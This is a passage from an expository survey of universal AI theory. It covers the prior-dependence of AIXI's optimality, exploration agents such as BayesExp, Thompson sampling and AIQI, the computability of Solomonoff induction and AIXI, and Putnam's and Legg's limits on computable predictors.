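The construction also affects tasks that seem easy. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, AIXI can stay forever with any machine whose average payout is positive. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it looks only one cycle ahead. When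 π prescribes a bit that is almost certainly wrong, it then has almost nothing to lose by choosing the other one.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also describes a prior under which AIXI has no preferences at all. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles. The machine that defines the prior first reads m random bits, one for each cycle. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment program. Each swap has probability 1/2, so every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of percepts. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This example is more artificial than the dogmatic prior, because every program for the machine is at least m bits long and the effect ends if the agent's lifetime is extended.

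Leike and Hutter agree that both machines are unnatural choices, but "natural" has proved hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define it by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and asking which machines would be most common in the long run. He found that no stable long-run distribution exists. One could instead require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. But this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine, and it might not exclude dogmatic priors either, because the interpreters that Leike and Hutter calculate are short when the policy π and the weights are simple.

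### What remains of the optimality argument

In 2003 Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and gave what he considered strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He had proved that AIXI, like the Solomonoff predictor, is Pareto optimal, which he considered necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI shares this property even with a policy that always does nothing. If a policy π were not Pareto optimal, another policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h. Now consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in h and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever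 if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment program needs to store only h and one action, so it is computable even if π is not.

Hutter had also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. No other policy can improve on AIXI once we weight the gains and losses in each environment by the prior. This is closely related to a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which in the notation used here becomes

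Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π in ν),

summed over all environments ν, where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The sum is simply the expected reward of π under the universal mixture. AIXI maximises this quantity by definition, so it has the highest possible score if the test uses the same universal machine as the agent.

AIXI can score very differently if its prior and the intelligence measure use different universal machines. Suppose AIXI's first action under its own prior is a, and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with a and 1 forever otherwise. If intelligence is measured with a mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal mixture under which the policy's score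 is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Even with the machine fixed, an agent can score highly without much of what we usually mean by intelligence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first 44 cycles carry 99 per cent of the weight, so a policy that looks up AIXI's actions for those cycles in a table, and then does nothing, scores within 0.01 of AIXI. With only two possible percepts per cycle, the table would need about 18 trillion entries. No general method exists for filling it in, but the table is finite, so the policy that uses it is computable.

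AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior. Hutter anticipated this when he suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction. He compared it to the standard solution for slot machines with unknown odds, which starts with a uniform prior over the odds and maximises expected reward. But this kind of optimality gives us a reason to use an agent only if we accept its prior, and an agent with the dogmatic prior is also optimal under its own prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the universal machine. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that AIXI is best on average over environments weighted by the prior, not in each environment separately.

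### Asymptotic optimality

A better criterion would not depend on the prior. One such criterion, that the agent's total reward come close to that of an agent who knows the environment from the start, is impossible to meet in general. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, the first action determines whether all future rewards are 1 or 0. Action 1 leads to rewards of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and action 0 does the reverse, so whichever action a policy takes first, it receives nothing in one of the two environments.

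Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement. After each history, we compare the expected future reward of the agent's policy with the highest that any policy could still obtain. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all cycles so far tends to zero, which allows occasional large gaps. The comparison starts from the agent's actual history, so an agent in hell has a gap of zero because no policy could do better there.

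Hutter claimed in 2003 that AIXI is asymptotically optimal, in a similar sense, for every environment "of relevance", and thought that a proof might be feasible. In 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The dogmatic prior gives an easy example for one particular AIXI, which earns 0.2 per cycle where it could earn 1, so its gap stays at 0.8.

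Leike and Hutter trace the failure to discounting, since an agent that discounts future rewards has too little time to recover the cost of exploring. Suppose the agent can safely receive 0.5 in every cycle. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that another action would pay 1 for ever, and otherwise expects that action to pay 0. One test would settle the matter. With γ = 0.9, a successful test is worth 1, and an unsuccessful one is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the agent loses one cycle's reward and then returns to the safe action. The test is worthwhile only if

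p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.45 > 0.5,

which means that p must exceed about 9 per cent. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, but it is still positive. If p is below the threshold, the agent does not test the action, and if p then stays constant, it never will. More computation would not help, because AIXI has already calculated the consequences of its beliefs exactly.

Other deterministic agents share AIXI's problem. In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adds that this holds even if the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value only has to settle below some fixed number smaller than 1/4. Roughly, if a deterministic policy stops testing some action after cycle T, there is an environment in which that action becomes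 valuable after cycle T. If it keeps testing forever, there is an environment in which it loses a substantial reward with every test.

### Adding exploration

Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, avoids AIXI's failure by exploring even when it does not expect exploration to increase its reward. It usually behaves like AIXI, but when it could still gain enough information about the environment, it spends a period collecting that information regardless of reward. These periods become rare enough for the average gap between its value and the optimal value to tend to zero. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal, whichever universal machine it uses. According to *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, some weakly asymptotically optimal agent is limit computable, so computation can approach it, but AIXI is not limit computable.

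A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before updating the weights and drawing again. An environment with a posterior weight of 5 per cent determines the agent's behaviour about one time in twenty. Leike's 2016 thesis proves that the expected gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. This is compatible with the result about deterministic policies, because Thompson sampling is random and the expected gap averages over its random choices. The agent can go on for ever making occasional tests that lose reward, provided that they become less and less likely.

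A Thompson sampling agent with the dogmatic prior above assigns weight 0.9 to the environment ν, which gives no reward after a deviation. If half of the remaining weight belongs to environments in which deviating is the best policy, the agent deviates on about one draw in twenty. If the dogma is false and the first deviation brings a reward, the agent rules out ν at once and can learn the rest of its environment. AIXI with the same prior would never discover that the dogma is false.

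If the dogma is true, the same behaviour is disastrous. The weight of ν remains at 0.9 as long as the agent follows π. If the chance of deviating also stays at one in twenty per draw, the agent has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, of deviating within a hundred draws. After deviating, it receives nothing, while AIXI continues to collect 0.2 per cycle. The Thompson agent still satisfies the optimality criterion, because no policy can obtain more than 0 after the mistake.

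Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is the right goal, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave and where the best policy is simple but may bring very little reward. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Avoiding all such actions would bring back AIXI's problem, because an agent cannot always tell whether a trap is real without testing it. They leave open what a good criterion would be.

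The conflict disappears if every mistake is reversible. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can always see the current state, the next state depends only on that state and the action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward is strongly asymptotically optimal if all its hypotheses are ergodic Markov decision processes and its effective horizon grows without limit. Because the horizon keeps growing, any test eventually becomes worth the reward it gives up, and because the agent can always return, it can recover from a bad outcome. Neither assumption holds for AIXI with a fixed discount factor in the class of all computable environments.

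### Learning action values directly

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all maintain hypotheses about how the environment works, but AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, only predicts the return of each available action. The return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles if AIQI takes that action now and then continues with its own policy. AIQI makes these predictions with a Bayesian mixture of return predictors. In most cycles it takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks one at random.

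The agent can learn from a return only after it has received all the rewards that the return includes. If H is 3, the return for an action in cycle 4 depends on the rewards in cycles 4, 5 and 6. AIQI therefore divides the cycles into series. With a spacing of 3, one series contains cycles 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the agent already knows the returns for cycles 1 and 4 when it predicts the return for cycle 7. The other cycles form two more series, each with its own mixture. The proof requires a spacing somewhat larger than H, so that the predictions are also accurate for a few hypothetical cycles ahead.

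Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1, in every environment covered by their assumptions. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it is enough to act at random once in a thousand cycles, divide the range of returns into a thousand levels, look 66 cycles ahead and use a spacing of 104 cycles. Since AIQI acts partly at random, the impossibility result for deterministic policies does not apply to it. The proof works for any positive prior weights on the predictors, so a bad prior cannot prevent success, though it can cause a delay that the theorem does not bound.

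The main assumption is that each mixture contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive weight to the correct predictor for its series. This is demanding because the correct predictor describes the returns that AIQI itself will obtain, which depend on its actions, and those actions depend on the mixture. AIXI does not have to predict its own actions, though Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that call the same device.

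AIQI also never stops taking random actions. With two actions and τ = 0.001, it takes any particular action by chance about once in 2,000 cycles. If that action is fatal, the agent will almost certainly take it eventually. The theorem allows this because, with γ = 0.9, such a rare accident hardly affects the expected reward over the next few dozen cycles, and once it has happened, no policy could do better.

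AIXI has a stronger guarantee than AIQI in one respect, learning to act well from data that another policy generated. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can learn to act optimally from such data in every environment of the class, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fail at this, even if we allow it a small error. Suppose action X gives a reward of 1 in the next cycle, but only if the agent follows it with Y, and the policy that generated the data followed X with Y one time in ten. In these data X brings an average reward of 0.1, so AIQI prefers an action that gives 0.3 at once. AIXI learns what happens after X and Y separately, so it can plan to take X and then Y.

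## How uncomputable Solomonoff induction and AIXI are

All the agents described so far had unlimited computation. A real computer cannot run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, but it can approximate some parts of them more closely than others.

### Approaching the prior from below

Running all programs in parallel gives only a lower bound for M(x), because a program that has printed nothing yet may still print x later. Suppose a learner has seen a single 1 and wants the probability that the next bit is also 1, which is M(11)/M(1). On a toy machine, the computation might go like this:

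| Steps run | Latest event | Lower bound for M(1) | Lower bound for M(11) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 2-bit program has printed 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 100 | A 3-bit program has printed 10 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | A 4-bit program has printed 1 | 7/16 | 1/4 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | The same 4-bit program has printed another 1 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | Nothing new | 7/16 | 5/16 | 0.71 |

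Suppose also that another 2-bit program, with weight 1/4, is still running and has printed nothing, and that all other programs begin their output with 0. If the silent program later prints 11, the correct ratio is 9/11, or 0.82. If it prints 10, the ratio is 5/11, or 0.45, and if it never prints anything, the ratio is 0.71. The long pause after step 10,000 does not show which ratio is correct, and a real universal machine has infinitely many silent programs.

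M is lower semicomputable, but its conditional probabilities are only limit computable. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two values of M, both approximated by lower bounds. These bounds never decrease as the computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall.

The failure of this method does not show that every method must fail. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* gives a short proof, due to Sterkenburg, that no program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the conditional probabilities. Suppose that one could. We could then build a sequence as follows:

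1. Search for a run of zeros after which the lower bound for "the next bit is 0" exceeds one half. The search always succeeds, because Solomonoff's learner becomes almost certain of another zero after enough of them.
2. Write down that run of zeros, followed by a 1.
3. Repeat from step 1, continuing the same sequence.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable and the learner's predictions must converge to it. But the sequence contains infinitely many 1s, and the learner gives each of them a probability below one half, which contradicts convergence. M is therefore not computable either, because otherwise we could compute the conditional probabilities by division.

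### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check.

- "Does program p halt within 1,000 steps?" needs no unbounded search. A computer can run p and see.
- "Is there a step at which p halts?" has one "there is", which makes it a Σ₁ question. A computer can confirm a yes, but it may wait forever for a no. The opposite claim, that p is still running at every step, is Π₁.
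- "For every n, is there a step at which p prints its nth bit?" asks whether p prints forever. This is a Π₂ question, and no finite run can confirm or refute it. Its opposite is Σ₂.
- "Does this infinite list contain a program that prints forever?" is a Σ₃ question, because it puts another "there is" in front.
- "Does every one of these infinitely many lists contain a program that prints forever?" is Π₄.

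A question is Δₙ if we can write it in both Σₙ and Πₙ form. Δ₁ questions are computable, and Δ₂ questions are limit computable. For example, whether the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is even is a Δ₂ question. We can compute whole-number estimates that approach K(x) from above and never increase, so they change only finitely often. K(x) is even if every estimate after some stage is even (the Σ₂ form), or equivalently if every stage is followed by a later one with an even estimate (the Π₂ form). A computer can answer according to its latest estimate, and its answers eventually settle.

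A machine with a halting oracle could compute anything in Δ₂. Computing everything in Δ₃ would require an oracle that decides whether machines with a halting oracle halt.

The level of a number such as M(x) is the level of the question of whether it exceeds a given fraction q. The level of a policy is the level of the question of whether it takes a given action after a given history. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* gives the following classification, where a policy is near-optimal if its value is always within some fixed ε > 0 of the best possible value.

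| Quantity | Level | What an ordinary computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior M(x) | Σ₁ | Produce rising lower bounds that converge to it |
| Conditional probabilities of M | Δ₂ | Make guesses that settle |
| Optimal AIXI | Δ₃ | Make guesses that may switch forever between equally good actions |
| Near-optimal AIXI | Δ₂ | Make guesses that settle |

The levels for AIXI are upper bounds, and they assume the recursive value function, one of two ways to define expected future reward. But optimal AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. If it were, a program could simulate AIXI and serve as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. Let this environment's weight in AIXI's prior be 2⁻²⁰. AIXI learns to predict the reward of its own policy, so its expected reward for continuing eventually falls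 below 2⁻²⁰. The environment predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls, and the expected reward for deviating is always at least 2⁻²⁰. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

### Exact ties

To choose between two actions, an agent has to compare their values. If the values differ, sufficiently good estimates will eventually show which is larger. If they are equal, which one looks larger may keep changing as the estimates improve, and the agent can never tell from the estimates that the two are tied.

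A simplified version of an environment from *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* shows that an optimal agent's choice can depend on whether two actions are exactly tied. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Action α leads to one of infinitely many states, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The nth state gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if program p ever prints its nth bit, and 0 otherwise. If p prints forever, the two actions have equal value. If p stops after 20 bits, α's value is lower by a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, about one part in a million. An optimal agent that prefers α in a tie therefore takes α exactly when p prints forever, which is a Π₂ question. In the full construction, the environment first draws the question at random and the agent observes it, so a single policy would have to answer all of them.

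This environment differs from the universal mixture, in which the other hypotheses could easily break a tie either way. If ties occurred in only finitely many histories, a finite table could list the choices for those histories, and a computer's guesses would eventually stop changing in all the others.

### Accepting a small loss

An almost optimal action is good enough for most purposes. Suppose that, while working on a decision, the computer switches its choice only when its estimate for another action is higher by more than 0.001. Small fluctuations around a tie then don't cause a switch, so the choice settles, and the chosen action is at most 0.001 worse than the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, such losses in every cycle add up to at most 0.01, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. Allowing this loss lowers AIXI from Δ₃ to Δ₂. The permitted loss can also shrink towards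 zero over the agent's lifetime, at any computable rate.

Near-optimal AIXI is not always computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a universal machine whose prior gives a large weight to the following environment. Once the history specifies a program p, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if p halts, and otherwise the environment produces no more percepts. The wrong choice falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8, so a computable policy that always came within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. A limit-computable agent can answer α at first and change its answer to β if p halts. It changes its answer at most once, but while p is running it cannot tell whether it will have to.

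Planning alone does not cause this difficulty. If the agent knows which computable probability measure its environment follows, and the discount is computable, then a near-optimal policy is computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, looking 44 cycles ahead is enough to come within 0.01 of the optimum. With two actions and two percepts per cycle, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible histories of that length, so the search is finite but infeasible in practice. AIXI, however, doesn't know its environment, and its mixture includes programs that may stop.

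### Rewards before the end

These programs cause a second problem for an agent with an infinite lifetime. The AIXI formula multiplies the total reward of m cycles by the probability of the complete m-cycle history. In his 2005 book, Hutter extended this to an infinite lifetime by discounting the rewards and letting m grow without limit, which gives the iterative value function. A history that ends before cycle m adds nothing to the sum, not even the rewards the agent received before the end, so in effect the agent counts only the rewards it gets in worlds that last forever.

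The recursive value function multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to the cycle in which the reward arrives, so later events cannot cancel that reward. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. If the first reward has the same weight in both cases, the recursive values are 1 and 0.01, and the iterative values are 0 and 0.01. An agent that uses the iterative function therefore chooses β, although α gives a hundred times as much reward. The two functions agree when the environment is certain to continue, but the universal mixture always leaves some probability that it ends.

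The recursive function is also easier to approximate. If no reward is negative, looking further ahead can only add to the expected reward, so longer computations give rising lower bounds. After some history, the agent must divide by the probability of that history, which makes the value limit computable. With the iterative function, looking further ahead can also remove rewards that the agent had already counted. A reward counts only if, for every later cycle, there is a step at which the environment outputs a percept, and whether this holds is again a Π₂ question. Optimal AIXI rises to Δ₄ and near-optimal AIXI to Δ₃. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, even near-optimal AIXI is then not limit computable.

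They also say that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the iterative function with an infinite lifetime and specially chosen machines. For the recursive function, they prove that optimal AIXI is no higher than Δ₃ and is not computable, so it could still be limit computable on some machines.

The same problem affects prediction. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, removing from M all programs that eventually stop printing leaves a mixture that is not limit computable for some universal machines. Solomonoff instead rescaled the predictions at each step so that the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to 1. The rescaled prior is limit computable and predicts just as well as M.

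It is less clear how an agent should interpret the missing probability. The recursive value function treats it as death, after which there is no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one can equally well treat it as ignorance about what happens next, and they examine an agent that then assumes the worst. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Always taking action 1 has a value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2/3. But if 1 is the lowest possible reward, an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 in every cycle. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

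If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation is all zeros, so the two interpretations give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter show that this value is lower semicomputable before the first cycle. They add that this does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI. An agent that compares two rising lower bounds still cannot tell whether the smaller one will later overtake the larger.

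### Hutter's earlier claim

In 2003, Hutter described AIXI as incomputable, "or more precisely, only asymptotically computable". This seems to conflict with the claim that AIXI is not limit computable, but his formula had a finite horizon, which makes the values of all actions limit computable, even with the iterative function. A program that keeps refining its estimates of these values will eventually rank every inferior action below the best one, and from then on it will guess only optimal actions. If several actions tie for best, its guesses may keep switching between them. Hutter's description is therefore right if it means that the program eventually gives only optimal actions, and wrong if it means that the output must converge to a single action. The description does not extend to the iterative function with an infinite lifetime, where for some machines a computer cannot approximate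 even near-optimal behaviour.

### An algorithm without a deadline

A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which a designer can stop at any moment to get an action. If the algorithm has run long enough, the action is good. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because a theory that no computer can approximate could not guide practical research.

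Limit computability is a weak requirement, because there is no general way to calculate how long an approximation must run. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes between approximating a number to a precision chosen in advance and approximating it to a precision that remains unknown. Limit computability provides only the second. Suppose a program could take any data and any desired accuracy and calculate a sufficient number of steps for approximating Solomonoff's conditional probabilities. Running the approximation for that many steps would then compute these probabilities, which are uncomputable. Any number of steps that a program can calculate from the data and the desired accuracy, such as 2ⁿ for n bits of data, is therefore too small in some cases.

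A robot that must act once a second has to stop the algorithm after a second, whatever stage it has reached. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm would eventually find a good action, but it gives no bound on how bad the current one is.

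## What no computable learner can predict

A time-bounded predictor always finishes its calculations, so it is computable. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a program can print. He was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) quotes Putnam's description of such a formula as a design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data.

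### Putnam's argument

In Sterkenburg's version, the argument shows that no predictor can meet both of these conditions:

1. The predictor learns every computable sequence. Whenever a program prints the data, the probability that the predictor gives to the actual next bit tends to 1.
2. The predictor is computable. A program can calculate its probabilities from any data it has seen so far.

Suppose a predictor meets condition 2. We can then write a program that uses the predictor to compute the probability of each possible next bit, prints the less likely one (or 0 if they are equally likely), adds it to the data and repeats. Every step finishes because the predictor is computable, so the program prints an infinite sequence. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it does not learn this sequence and violates condition 1.

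If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it may be unable to tell which bit is less likely. But it can calculate both probabilities to within 0.01 and print the bit with the lower estimate. The printed bit then never has a probability above 0.51, so the argument still works.

As an example, take Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 after n bits as (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2).

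| Bit | Data so far | Probability of 1 | Bit printed | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The result is the alternating sequence 010101…. Laplace's rule gives the first six bits a total probability of 1/140, while a fair coin gives them 1/64.

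A slightly richer predictor learns this sequence at once. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to "the bits alternate, starting with 0" and 0.9 to Laplace's rule. After the same six bits, the alternating hypothesis has about 94 per cent of the weight. But this predictor is also computable, so there is another sequence it cannot learn. At the start it gives 0 a probability of 0.55, so the program prints a 1, which eliminates the alternating hypothesis. The sequence continues 100101…, which is 10 followed by the alternating sequence. We could add this sequence as a hypothesis too, but the new predictor would also fail on some sequence. The same is true of a predictor with an infinite list of hypotheses, as long as a program can calculate its predictions.

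Solomonoff's learner meets condition 1 because it violates condition 2. There is a sequence in which every bit is the one the learner assigns the lower probability, but no program prints that sequence. A predictor with an oracle for the halting problem can learn every sequence that an ordinary program prints, but it fails on some sequence that a program with the same oracle prints. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

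### No universal computable measure

Putnam's argument also shows why no computable probability measure dominates all other computable measures. Suppose a computable measure ξ did. The sequence that defeats ξ is computable, so some computable measure gives it probability 1. Since ξ dominates that measure, the probability that ξ gives to the first n bits of the sequence would stay above some fixed positive number for every n. But each bit at least halves this probability, so it is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

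Some smaller classes do have a universal member, such as the trivial class that contains only the fair coin. But a class has no universal member if it contains the defeating sequence of each of its members. One such class is the class of all measures that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the length of the data. If the nth prediction takes at most n³ steps, for example, a program can produce the first n bits of the defeating sequence in roughly n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial.

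Carnap and Putnam were interested in hypotheses that are sentences in a scientific language, which makes the problem harder. Mercier and colleagues examine a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on what can be proved instead of what is true, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

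### Adding a time limit

Suppose a predictor takes at most a million steps per prediction. The program for its defeating sequence runs the predictor once per bit and reverses the answer, so it needs only a few more steps per bit than the predictor does. The program is also only slightly longer, since it adds just a short routine to the predictor's code. Whatever time limit we choose, the predictor therefore fails on a sequence that takes only slightly more time to compute than the limit allows.

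Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the same holds for limits on memory and other resources, provided that reversing one bit uses little of the limited resource. Choosing answers at random does not help the predictor, because the program can calculate the chance of each answer and print the less likely one.

Putnam's argument allows a slow predictor to learn all faster environments. For example, a predictor can learn any environment generated by a 20-bit program that takes at most 1,000 steps per bit of output. It runs all such programs, which takes about a billion steps per prediction, and eliminates those that have been wrong. The sequence that defeats this predictor also takes about a billion steps per bit, far more than any of the environments the predictor was meant to learn. Putnam's argument leaves open whether a predictor could learn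 these environments in, say, 10,000 steps per prediction.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg asks what a computable predictor can achieve if it only has to learn simple sequences, those that a short program can print. His predictors always output a definite bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Some complex sequences are very easy to learn. If a million random bits are followed by endless zeros, the predictor that always names 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity n is harder, but Legg shows that it is possible:

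1. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print for ever, and store h in the predictor.
2. After k bits of data, run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
3. Among those h programs, find the ones that agree with the data, and predict the next bit of the first one in a fixed order.

Suppose only three programs matter. One prints ones forever, one alternates between ones and zeros forever, and one prints 11 and then runs forever without printing anything more. Then h is 2. After two bits of data, the predictor waits until two programs have printed a third bit, and ignores the third program. Without the value of h, it could not determine whether to keep waiting for that program.

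Storing h takes about n bits. For n = 100, the predictor needs about 114 bits plus a fixed routine. Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of nearly n. By Putnam's argument, a predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the routine that reverses its answers takes 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence of complexity at most 1,050. So no program can calculate h for every n, because a short program could then replace the stored number, and the predictor would be too simple to learn all these sequences.

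There are even individual sequences that no short predictor can learn. To construct one, Legg defines a predictor that always copies whichever predictor of fewer than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far, then chooses each bit of the sequence to make that prediction wrong. The predictor being copied is therefore wrong every time, so the number of mistakes grows without limit for every predictor of fewer than n bits. The sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n bits.

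Nobody will encounter such a sequence in practice, because it takes far too long to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits some program prints in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n bits of data, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program that agrees with the data. After 50 bits, a single prediction takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

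### Powerful predictors that cannot be proved to be powerful

Legg also proves that beyond some complexity, no mathematical proof can identify the predictors he has shown to exist. Given any fixed set of axioms that proves no false statements, a program can search through all proofs for one that establishes "predictor p learns every sequence up to complexity n", and print p if it finds one. For large n, that program would be a description of p far shorter than n bits, but p must have a complexity of almost n bits, so the search never succeeds. The proof that no program computes K uses the same contradiction. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines, such proofs stop being possible when n is around 1,000.

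Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. This may be too pessimistic, because his theorem rules out proofs that a predictor learns *all* sequences up to complexity n, including those that take an astronomical time to compute. He also proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that a program prints within the 2ⁿ limit. He recognises that limiting only the sequences' computation time makes the problem trivial, and suggests also limiting the predictor and asking how quickly it learns.

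### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Cryptographers use sequences that are quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impossible to predict in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the numerical library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

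A generator is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every fixed c as the seed length k grows. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure if and only if no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of its output with a success rate more than negligibly above one half.

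Suppose a 2,000-bit generator program runs on a random 128-bit seed. Together they form a 2,128-bit program that prints the data, so Solomonoff's learner makes at most 2,128 mistakes. The table compares this limit with the expected mistakes of a polynomial-time predictor, assuming the predictor's advantage is too small to notice at this seed length.

| Bits predicted | Limit for Solomonoff's learner | Expected mistakes in polynomial time |
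|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,128 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,128 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,128 | 500,000,000 |

After a million bits, Solomonoff's learner has predicted at least 99.8 per cent of them correctly, and the polynomial-time predictor about 50 per cent.

More data would not help the polynomial-time predictor. After a few hundred bits, almost certainly only one seed fits the data, so the data already determine the rest of the sequence, but the predictor would still have to find that seed. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, and a computer that tests 10¹⁸ a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

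This limitation is more serious than the one Putnam's argument shows. His sequence is tailored to one predictor and takes slightly more time to compute than that predictor takes to run. The generator may use only a few hundred steps per bit, and predictors with billions of times as much computation can still fail to predict its output. Giving less weight to slow programs, as the speed prior does, would not solve the problem, because the correct program is fast. For any seed, a fast predictor that contains the seed makes no mistakes, but a learner that doesn't know the seed has no feasible way to find that predictor.

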